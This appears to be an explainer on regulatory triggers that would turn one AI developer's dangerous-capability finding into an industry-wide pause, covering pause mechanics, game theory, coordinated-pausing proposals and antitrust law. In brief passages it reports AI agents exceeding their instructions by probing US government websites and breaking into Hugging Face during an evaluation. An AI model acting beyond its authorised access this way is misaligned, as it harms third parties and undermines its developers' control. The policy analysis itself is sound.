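# Regulatory triggers that turn one AI developer's threshold finding into an industry-wide pause

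## What an industry-wide pause trigger is

An industry-wide pause trigger is a rule that restricts every AI developer at the same level when one of them discovers a dangerous capability in its own model. That developer reports the discovery to a regulator, the regulator checks it, and all the companies concerned temporarily stop the same activities. The rule is meant to remove the disadvantage a company suffers when it stops alone.

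Suppose a company has trained a new model and, before releasing it, asks biologists to test it. One group of experienced virologists works through a set of planning and design problems with the model's help, and another group works without it. The first group gets much closer to an agent more dangerous than any now known. The company concludes that the model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon. It can keep the model in-house, strengthen the safeguards and delay training the next one. But two rivals are a few weeks from the same point, and neither knows of the result or would have to act on it. If the first company waits three months, the same capability arrives anyway, perhaps from a company that never looked for it, and the first company has lost its lead. Under a trigger, the company would report its result to the regulator, which would order all three companies to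 stop once it was satisfied that the result was sound.

### The terms

All three companies in the example are frontier developers, meaning they build AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The biologists ran a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed its older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk. Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered LAB-Bench, an open set of biology questions.

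A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards or pause. The OpenAI policy quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" when it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given them. It reaches "Critical" when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the engineering or synthesis of a threat with no human involved. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment at High, and during development as well at Critical, even if it has no plans to deploy the model. The model in the example has crossed something like the Critical threshold, so a regulator would have reason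 to restrict training as well as sales.

Companies set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such a policy, and nine of the policies contained capability thresholds. Many of the actions in these frameworks rest on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", which require a specific response when a model reaches a predefined threshold. An industry-wide pause trigger also starts with a finding about one company's model, but the response applies to all frontier developers.

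A threshold finding is a developer's or evaluator's conclusion that a model has reached a capability threshold, whether or not any harm has occurred. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in September 2026 OpenAI warned several US federal agencies that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. That warning was an incident report, and the agencies could check it against their own systems. The Department of Education announced that it had found no evidence of any impact on its website or databases. Nobody outside the company could check the virologists' results in this way. A threshold finding exists at first only in the developer's records, and a regulator learns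 of it only if the developer ran the test and passes the result on.

One event can give a developer both an incident to report and evidence of what its models can do. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The logs of the incident also contained evidence of the models' capabilities.

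### From test to release

*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a company that finds a danger should pause, and that its rivals should pause too when they hear of it. The chain below adds a regulator to these steps. "Release", the last link, means the end of the restrictions, not the release of a model.

1. Test. The developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations on its own model, or lets an outside evaluator run them. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, would start earlier. In that proposal, forecasting systems with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes estimate the probability of, say, a biological disaster over the next one to twelve months, and the forecasts themselves serve as the trigger.

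2. Finding. The developer or the evaluator concludes that the model has reached a threshold. The conclusion is often less definite than that. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold crossed. A law would have to settle whether "we cannot rule it out" counts as a finding. If it does, pauses will be more frequent and some will turn out to have been needless. If it does not, a developer can put off the moment by leaving its tests inconclusive.

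3. Notice. The developer, from here on the reporting developer, sends the finding and the evidence for it to the regulator. A workable rule would set a deadline and keep the notice confidential, since the evidence may itself be of use to someone who wants a weapon.

4. Confirmation. The regulator, with its own testers or outside ones, decides whether the finding is sound. It cannot simply take the company's word, because companies measure different things. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives the example of Meta, whose framework calls for safeguards only when a model has every capability that a given threat scenario needs, while OpenAI or Anthropic may act on partial signs. A model that one company reports might therefore pass at another. Before it binds companies that found nothing, the regulator needs a common standard to hold the result against.

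5. Restrictions. The regulator orders an industry-wide pause, a temporary stop to specified training, deployment or research that binds every frontier developer within its reach. The order has to name the activities, and it has to name the companies. A follower, meaning a developer some months behind the frontier, may fall outside it and carry on working.

6. Investigation. The reporting developer and the regulator, with outside specialists, work out how the capability arises, whether rival models have it or soon will, and which safeguards contain it. Rivals may have to open their own models to the same tests.

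7. Release. The regulator lifts the restrictions, either for everyone at once or for each developer as it shows that its safeguards are adequate. The choice matters to the companies, because a release one by one rewards whoever fixes the problem first.

Until the regulator receives the notice, one company does everything at its own expense and on its own judgement. After that the regulator decides, and companies that had no part in the test bear much of the cost. A responsible developer will presumably hold its model back as soon as it has the finding, so it pauses alone until the regulator confirms the finding, which is the situation the trigger was meant to prevent. A regulator that needs two months to confirm a finding gives little help to a company whose rivals are three weeks behind.

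### How it differs from other ways of stopping

Several measures that governments and companies have proposed or tried in 2026 resemble an industry-wide pause trigger but differ in what starts them and whom they bind.

| Measure | What starts it | Whom it binds | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A confirmed threshold finding about one developer's model | Every frontier developer within the regulator's reach | The regulator's decision that safeguards are adequate |
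| General moratorium | A law or agreement, with no finding about any model | Everyone doing the prohibited work | A date or condition in the law, if it has one |
| One company's pause | That company's own decision | That company | That company's own decision |
| Single-model block | An official order about one model | The developer of that model | A withdrawal of the order, usually after a fix |

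A general moratorium needs no test result. For example, the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a ban has the advantage over a trigger that it does not depend on companies testing well and reporting honestly, but it gives people no particular problem to work on while they wait. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar complaint about the 2023 calls for a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones, so it was never clear what developers would have done with the extra time. With a trigger, developers would have at least part of an answer, because the pause begins with a known capability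 in a known model. Amodei now wants the industry to slow down, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

A company can pause its own development without anyone's permission, but its pause doesn't bind other companies. Condon reported that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its latest models, its second pause in three months, and committed to resuming only once it was confident of additional safeguards. Promises to pause also bind only the company that makes them. Eight of the twelve safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contained conditions for halting development, but each company wrote those conditions for its own models. All twelve frameworks also provide for later changes, so a company can rewrite a promise it finds too burdensome.

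A government power to block a single model comes closest to an industry-wide pause trigger. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft of September 2026 would give the US government power to block unsafe models. A House bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. These orders would be compulsory, like those from a pause trigger, but would apply only to the company whose model caused the alarm.

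A regulator that can block individual developers may not need a trigger. If it held every developer to the same threshold, it could stop each rival that reached it a few weeks later, and companies that had built nothing dangerous could keep working in the meantime. This works only if the regulator catches every developer at the threshold, and a rival with weaker tests or a different threshold could cross the dangerous point without noticing. By the time a rival is blocked, the dangerous model also already exists on its computers, where staff may be using it and thieves may try to steal it. The reporting developer's lead still shrinks while it waits. A trigger deals with these problems by stopping rivals before anyone has shown that their models are dangerous, which is also the hardest thing about it to justify. The case for a trigger over separate blocks is therefore strongest when rivals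 are very close together and outside testing is poor. If the next company is a year behind, or if inspectors test every model during training, separate blocks would provide most of the same protection with less disruption.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

No jurisdiction appears to have such a trigger in force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has its signatories define measurable tiers of risk. Both provisions, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, deal with a developer's own models and place no duty on its rivals. Six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants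 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The same month, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Developers have since proposed going further. Amodei has outlined legislation to pace the frontier, and OpenAI's essay of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards.

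Interest rose this year mainly because AI began to speed up the development of its own successors and because the Hugging Face break-in showed a swarm of agents attacking targets that nobody had given them. Amodei says these two developments changed his mind about slowing down. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to build ways to control the pace of AI development. The signatories warn that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the tools to coordinate across the frontier do not yet exist.

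## What a developer loses by pausing alone

A developer that pauses alone, like the company in the virology example, loses its lead while its rivals keep working towards the same capability. It also loses revenue, and it loses influence because governments, customers and researchers listen most to whoever has the best model. If the danger arrives anyway, the developer will have given up all this and made the world little safer.

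The argument's strength depends mainly on how close the rivals are. Unless its pause persuades another developer to stop, a leader can delay the first appearance of a capability by no more than its lead. If the next company is six weeks behind, a year-long pause by the leader alone delays the capability by six weeks. A pause by a developer in second place doesn't delay it at all. Leads are short at present. Amodei's latest essay, as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the US frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Anthropic, expects the company to end up with less than a month of usable lead in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*.

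A lead also lets a developer be cautious. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that companies reduce risk through steps that use time or resources, such as closer monitoring or delay when something looks dangerous, and that they can take these steps only while they are ahead. Decker expects that if the leaders stopped now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

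### Two developers and two choices

Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, and each must either continue or pause. The table shows their incentives using illustrative numbers, which stand for everything each company itself cares about, including revenue, competitive position and its own exposure to a disaster.

| | B continues | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | A: −5, B: −5 | A: +6, B: −10 |
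| A pauses | A: −10, B: +6 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If B continues, A loses 5 by continuing and 10 by pausing. If B pauses, A gains 6 by continuing and loses 2 by pausing. Continuing is therefore better for A whatever B does, by 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. B reasons the same way, so both continue and end up with −5, although both would have preferred the −2 from a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

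A binding trigger removes the two outcomes in which one developer pauses and the other does not. What remains is a choice between −5 each and −2 each, and both companies should favour the rule. (Whether a company that has made a dangerous finding would then report it or hide it is a separate problem.)

The table covers only the two companies. Their losses total 4 whether one of them pauses or both do, so with these numbers a joint pause leaves the industry as a whole no better off than a lone one, though it spreads the losses more evenly. The other reason to prefer a joint pause is that it postpones the danger to the public, which a lone pause may not do.

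The result also depends on the +6 for continuing while the other developer pauses. Suppose each developer feared its own next model enough that this payoff was −3 instead. Each would then rather pause if the other did, so neither would have a reason to break a joint pause. The obstacle would be trust, and good inspection might be enough to overcome it without compulsion. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and for China. That can't be true of two players who face the table above and choose only once, so the disagreement is about the payoffs or whether the players meet again.

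### What developers say

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, and some companies' policies let them loosen safeguards when rivals have none. A few months later, the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design and build their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's view that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. The Institute also warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. Because the essay came out after the February decision, it is only indirect evidence of why Anthropic dropped its commitment.

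In the same essay, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. A company with the payoffs in the table would break that promise as soon as its rivals had stopped, since it would then stand to gain 6. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic values these outcomes differently and mainly needs assurance about the others, or whether its promise would need enforcing like anyone else's. A regulator would be unwise to assume that every company mainly needs assurance, because one developer that values the +6 is enough to spoil a voluntary pause.

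The usual evidence that rivals would carry on if one developer paused is the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. However, the letter is better evidence of how developers respond to a public appeal than of how they respond to a rival's pause, because no leading developer had stopped first.

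Each company may also believe it is the careful one. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticises the view that a safety-minded company must "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness" whatever its rivals do. Alexander would prefer a global pause but, failing that, wants the leading safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts, and to spend the time on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. A company that stops too early has no lead left when it matters most. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this plan amounts in practice to the openly nationalist case for racing, since in both cases people who believe they are the good side accelerate to get there first. If several developers reason this way, they all keep going, each with a respectable motive. The reply weakens the moral case for racing,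 but a developer that stops alone would still lose just as much.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Two developers have paused alone this autumn, although under the payoffs in the table none ever would. OpenAI paused first, in September. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks, to January at the earliest. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to steal to copy it. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no specific security incident or concern prompted the decision. The delay therefore did not follow from a threshold finding, and it is weak evidence of how a company behaves when it has found something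 alarming.

The company's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, gives a rise of about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading. Investors would probably have sold if they had expected pausing alone to ruin the company.

This is weak evidence, though. The stock was eleven days old and volatile. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that it closed its first day at just over $97. It then dipped below the offer price of $83 the week before the announcement, so the rise took it roughly back to where it had started. Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors, which investors may have liked better than the delay. Rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which Anthropic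 has not confirmed, had circulated over the weekend. And the company had just raised $81 billion in its share offering, so it could bear a delay more easily than a developer short of cash. At most, one can infer that a rich company can announce a short delay to an unfinished model without an immediate fall in its share price. Investors might react very differently to a year's pause, or to one that took existing products off the market. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, noted that the company now faces shareholder pressure to profit from the technology.

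The safety gained seems to have been small as well. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, used its model of AI progress to estimate the delay's effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. That is about one day for every two to three weeks of postponed pretraining.

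Lifland's comparison suggests that the six-week delay has little effect because it held up one training run while Anthropic's other research and development went on, not because the danger arrives anyway. The group estimates that a 14-day wait before each new model can help improve its successors, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. This much shorter wait has a larger effect because it interrupts the work that speeds up everything else. A trigger that stopped only pretraining at every company could therefore be binding and still achieve very little. The estimate also measures only delay, so it leaves out the possibility that the model may be safer when it comes if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal.

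Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, while Amodei wants the law to impose 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. The company will thus accept alone between a sixth and a quarter of the delay it would accept if everyone had to wait, which gives a rough idea of how much it thinks it would lose by going alone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this indefensible. Assuming six more generations of models before humans lose the power to stop them, Häggström calculates that the wait would gain 84 days at best, and argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance of delay without conditions. That may well be right as a moral claim, but it doesn't help predict what companies will do, and on that question the record supports the table. In early November, before the delay, ABC News'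 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a monitoring group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

### Whether others follow

The argument so far treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed. Amodei has long held that one company can change it through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Once a company publishes its safety techniques, others can adopt them. Responsible practices also attract good staff, and sometimes customers, so competitors copy them. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. The critic CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

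Amodei uses this to defend building AI carefully, not pausing. But the same mechanism could mean that a developer would lose less by pausing alone than the table suggests, if researchers preferred to work for a company that had shown it would stop. It could also make rivals more likely to stop. Amodei concedes that a company can have this influence, though less of it, when it isn't in the lead, so a developer overtaken during a pause does not lose all its influence.

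Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses that concession to argue that Anthropic also draws others into a faster race by staying at the front, and has less excuse for doing so if it can set an example from second place. Mowshowitz adds that job candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of its value in recruiting. Another difficulty is that the practices most likely to spread are those that require companies to give up little, such as publishing a risk analysis because a competitor did. A company that copies a pause gives up the advantage it gained when its competitor paused.

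A lone pause can be temporary. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company stop training on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. Suppose the numbers in the table build up evenly over a year, and A pauses for a tenth of it, about five weeks. If B ignores the pause and A resumes, A ends the year at −5.5, slightly worse than the −5 it would have had without pausing, and B ends at −3.9. If B joins after the five weeks and both stay paused, A ends at −2.8 and B at −1.2. B now does better by joining, because it can no longer count on A to stay paused while B continues. The attempt is worthwhile for A if the chance that B joins is at least about 19%.

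This is a better argument for pausing first than an appeal to conscience, and A would lose only a modest amount by trying. But it works only if A can see what B is doing. Otherwise, B could announce that it had joined the pause, keep training in secret, and benefit from A's pause for as long as A believed the announcement.

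## Coordinated pausing and the antitrust problem

A developer that wants its rivals to pause when it does needs their promise beforehand and a way to check that they keep it. *Coordinated Pausing*, a September 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways frontier developers could arrange this, ranging from public pressure to a legal duty. A private contract would bind companies more firmly than public pressure, but it might break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. This legal risk is one of the main reasons to involve a regulator.

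### What stops, and what happens meanwhile

Coordinated pausing has five steps. Developers or outside testers run dangerous-capability evaluations on every frontier model. When a model fails a set of these evaluations, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work. During the pause, the developer and outside specialists investigate the capability and put safeguards in place. Work resumes only when the models reach a safety threshold.

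The pause covers four activities. First, developers stop current training runs and postpone scheduled ones, including the later training that adapts a model to users' preferences. Second, they pause deployment of the failed model and similar models. Third, they restrict access to similar models already on the market. They can do this only if customers reach the model through the company's own servers, so Alaga and Schuett want participants not to release frontier models for download. Finally, developers stop publishing related research, which might help others build a model with the same capability.

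Alaga and Schuett think developers should arguably stop the related research too, but they are less sure of this. This matters more now than in 2023, because the AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that holding up one training run while other research continues gains only a few days. Alaga and Schuett also warn that capabilities could leap after a pause if developers spend it improving their methods on small models, then apply all the improvements at once when they regain full computing power. But developers can't stop all research, because the pause is supposed to give them time for safety work, and some safety techniques also make models more capable. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests limiting the data and computing power available for such work and capping any resulting capability gains.

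The developer begins the investigation by cutting the model off from outside networks and guarding it against theft, perhaps with security strong enough to keep out foreign states. It then tries to find out why the model failed, retrains it to be safer, and adds controls such as a staged release or limits on who may use it. Rivals take corresponding measures with their own models. They could in theory help with the investigation, but Alaga and Schuett doubt they would, partly because of confidentiality and antitrust concerns. The pause may not end until the model passes harder and more varied tests than those it failed.

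### Four ways to organise it

The four versions assign the work to different people. The last column gives Felstead's assessment of the legal risk in the United States.

| Version | Who tests | Who notifies rivals | Who enforces | Who ends the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside testers or both | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself | Low |
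| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | High |
| Mutual auditor | The shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Intermediate |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator | None for obeying the law |

Under voluntary pausing, developers publish their evaluation results before releasing a model, and outside researchers can then press the developer and its rivals to stop. This needs no contract or law, and people can adjust their demands quickly if a capability turns out to be more or less dangerous than expected. But a company can ignore the pressure. Rivals would probably want to resume before the developer that found the danger does, which could again leave that developer pausing alone.

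A pausing agreement is a contract between developers. Each developer promises to have an outside auditor test its models, to tell the others if a model fails, and to pause when any developer reports a failure. An independent arbitrator settles disputes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could instead make these promises a condition of membership.

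A company could still break the contract and pay the penalty. In the earlier example with two developers, a company that abandons a joint pause raises its payoff from −2 to +6, so the penalty would have to exceed 8 to deter it. If the other company discovered only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to exceed 16. Each company loses only 5 in an unrestrained race, so by signing it would risk a penalty larger than the harm it hopes to avoid. Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign such a contract.

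With a mutual auditor, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor. The auditor tests everyone's frontier models, tells all the developers when a model fails, and decides when they may resume after a pause. Since it applies the same tests and thresholds to every company, a model that fails at one company would also fail at another. Its access to the models also lets it check, to some extent, whether the other developers have stopped, which a developer pausing on its own cannot do.

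Developers may hesitate to give a single auditor this much power over their revenue. If they chose different auditors instead, a developer could look for a lenient one, and the auditors would need to agree on a common threshold. A careless auditor could also add to the danger, because in some evaluations testers deliberately try to bring out harmful behaviour. Alaga and Schuett compare these evaluations to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it.

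The fourth version is the closest to an industry-wide pause trigger. A law requires every frontier developer to hire an outside auditor to test all its frontier models. If a model fails, the developer must pause and notify the regulator immediately. The regulator alerts the other developers, which suspend similar work. The auditor then investigates with the developer's cooperation and under the regulator's supervision. The regulator can investigate and fine companies that it suspects of continuing the work. It also decides when work may resume, on the auditor's recommendation. As a variation, the government could license private auditors to order and lift pauses themselves, and only supervise the auditors.

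In this version, the regulator alerts rivals without first checking the finding, because an outside auditor has already done the testing. The reporting developer might therefore pause alone for days instead of months. But one faulty test could stop the whole industry, so much depends on the auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays.

Alaga and Schuett expect compliance to be highest under a legal duty to pause, which is also the only version in which a democratically accountable body takes part in the decision. But they note that laws take time, companies may lobby for weak ones, and a government may expect its regulator to go easy on the industry. They still conclude that the law should eventually require pauses. Until then they favour the mutual auditor, which they consider close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. They rank a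 pausing agreement third and voluntary pausing last, as a stopgap.

As evidence of support, *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities across the board) should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey statement did not mention rivals, so the result is better evidence of support for a developer's own pause than for a coordinated one. The statement also did not define "sufficiently dangerous," so experts with very different thresholds in mind could all agree with it.

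Alaga and Schuett leave the same gap in their scheme. They say the danger threshold should be high, because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models pass, and they propose no figure. They also do not define which models count as "similar". They mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria, but do not say how close two models would have to be. A contract or law would have to define the term, because a company required to stop work on "similar" models will want to read the word narrowly.

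### Why competitors cannot simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. Agreements to limit how much companies produce or sell, known as output restrictions, are a standard example. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court classified it as an output restriction, the developers could not defend it by proving that the model was dangerous.

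A court might not treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about television rights to college football, the Supreme Court described limits on output as ordinarily illegal per se but did not apply that rule, because teams can't offer a football game without agreeing on some rules. Developers would have trouble using this argument, since they can offer AI models without agreeing to a pause. They might do better to argue that a pause following a failed safety test is a new kind of arrangement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that courts may decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with.

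Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by its members, arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was bad for it. Developers who defended a pause by saying that racing made them careless would be making much the same argument.

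Felstead suggests that a court might distinguish the two cases and be more lenient towards a monitored pause, because the harm from frontier AI could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had never bought anything from the developers. The scale of the harm is probably the better distinction, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. It is hard to predict how much weight judges would give to scale.

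The ruling still influences how antitrust specialists think about AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts on agreements to slow AI development. One expert thought the engineers' case arguably prevents the authorities from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. The same expert feared that if safety could justify such harm, other social aims would soon be used to justify it too.

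A developer also has to consider how many parties can take it to court. The Department of Justice can bring civil and criminal cases, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones, and state attorneys general can act too. Private plaintiffs, who bring most US antitrust suits, can recover three times their loss. If a three-month joint pause reduced the value of 50 million customers' subscriptions by $5 a month each, their loss would be $750 million and the damages could reach $2.25 billion. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against a pause even if they expect to win, because the company would first face years of litigation.

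Four subscribers to AI services have already sued. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes the case, filed in California in September on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies made an illegal deal to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for coordinated deceleration and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. The suit shows that companies can be taken to court over very little coordination, but it is little evidence that the claim is sound. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and public support for an essay falls short of a promise to stop anything.

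European law creates a similar problem. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and such agreements are void. Alaga and Schuett warn that a coordinated commitment to pause, or even talks between developers about their plans to pause, could violate it. The article also covers "concerted practices", which are looser than a contract, so developers could violate it without signing anything. Article 101(3) exempts some agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. These agreements must go no further than necessary and must not let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A pause by every frontier developer might well fail that last condition.

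### How much risk each version carries

Felstead ranks the four versions by antitrust risk. Voluntary pausing carries little risk because Section 1 applies only to agreements, and a company that decides by itself to stop hasn't made one. A pausing agreement carries the most risk because the companies commit to supplying less, and a court might condemn that without considering their reasons. The mutual auditor falls between these two, and pausing to obey a legal duty would not violate antitrust law.

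A company's own decision can easily become an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead reasons that merely stopping competition would be OpenAI's own decision. But the other company would presumably have to consent to the assistance, and the two might then have an agreement to restrict output.

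Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers can lower the risk by making their commitments independently, not mentioning plans to pause when they tell others about a dangerous capability, and passing information through a third party. These steps may satisfy lawyers, but they weaken the pause, because a developer that can't ask whether its rivals will stop doesn't get the assurance it needs before stopping itself. Felstead considers this the central difficulty. A pause works because companies commit to it, notify each other, verify that everyone has stopped, and punish those who cheat, and a plaintiff could use each of these steps as evidence of an agreement.

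The two analyses differ on the mutual auditor. Alaga and Schuett suppose that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, although they say they are not antitrust experts. Felstead is less confident. Each developer still promises to stop when another developer's model fails, so one company's test result reduces another company's output, no matter who reports the result. An independent auditor and objective tests that leave the auditor no discretion would help the developers argue that the rule of reason applies, but that argument might fail.

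Felstead's view seems more convincing. A developer has little reason to sign such a contract unless its rivals sign the same one, and a court could infer a common plan from that. The version that Alaga and Schuett considered most promising in the short term is therefore riskier than they thought. A company considering it would be wise to consult the authorities first.

### Why a legal duty largely removes the problem

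A developer that stops because a statute requires it to has not conspired with anyone. Felstead calls such a statute the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. Even the subscribers suing the four companies say they don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency to regulate AI. One member of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel, who opposed any antitrust exemption, thought the best policy was to regulate AI in advance.

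The protection covers only what companies are required to do. In the fourth version, Alaga and Schuett describe the regulator as "asking" other developers to suspend similar activities. If it only asks, each company can still refuse. Companies that respond by agreeing among themselves what to stop, and for how long, may have made the kind of agreement that Section 1 prohibits. An order that names the companies, the activities and the conditions for release leaves them much less to agree on.

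Obeying the order would also not excuse anything the companies added to it. They could not safely agree to stay paused after the regulator released them, or use a meeting about safeguards to compare prices and release dates. Each company would be safer dealing with the regulator separately.

A statutory fine, like a contractual penalty, has to exceed what a company gains by ignoring a pause. But a regulator can use its investigative powers to find breaches that rivals would miss, and a company cannot escape a statutory duty by declining to sign a contract.

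### Routes short of a legal duty

Even if Congress does not require pauses, the US government could give companies some protection for a voluntary one. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Felstead also expects that joint testing and the exchange of incident reports would usually be lawful under the rule of reason. Miller is probably right about most kinds of cooperation, but a joint pause is harder to protect.

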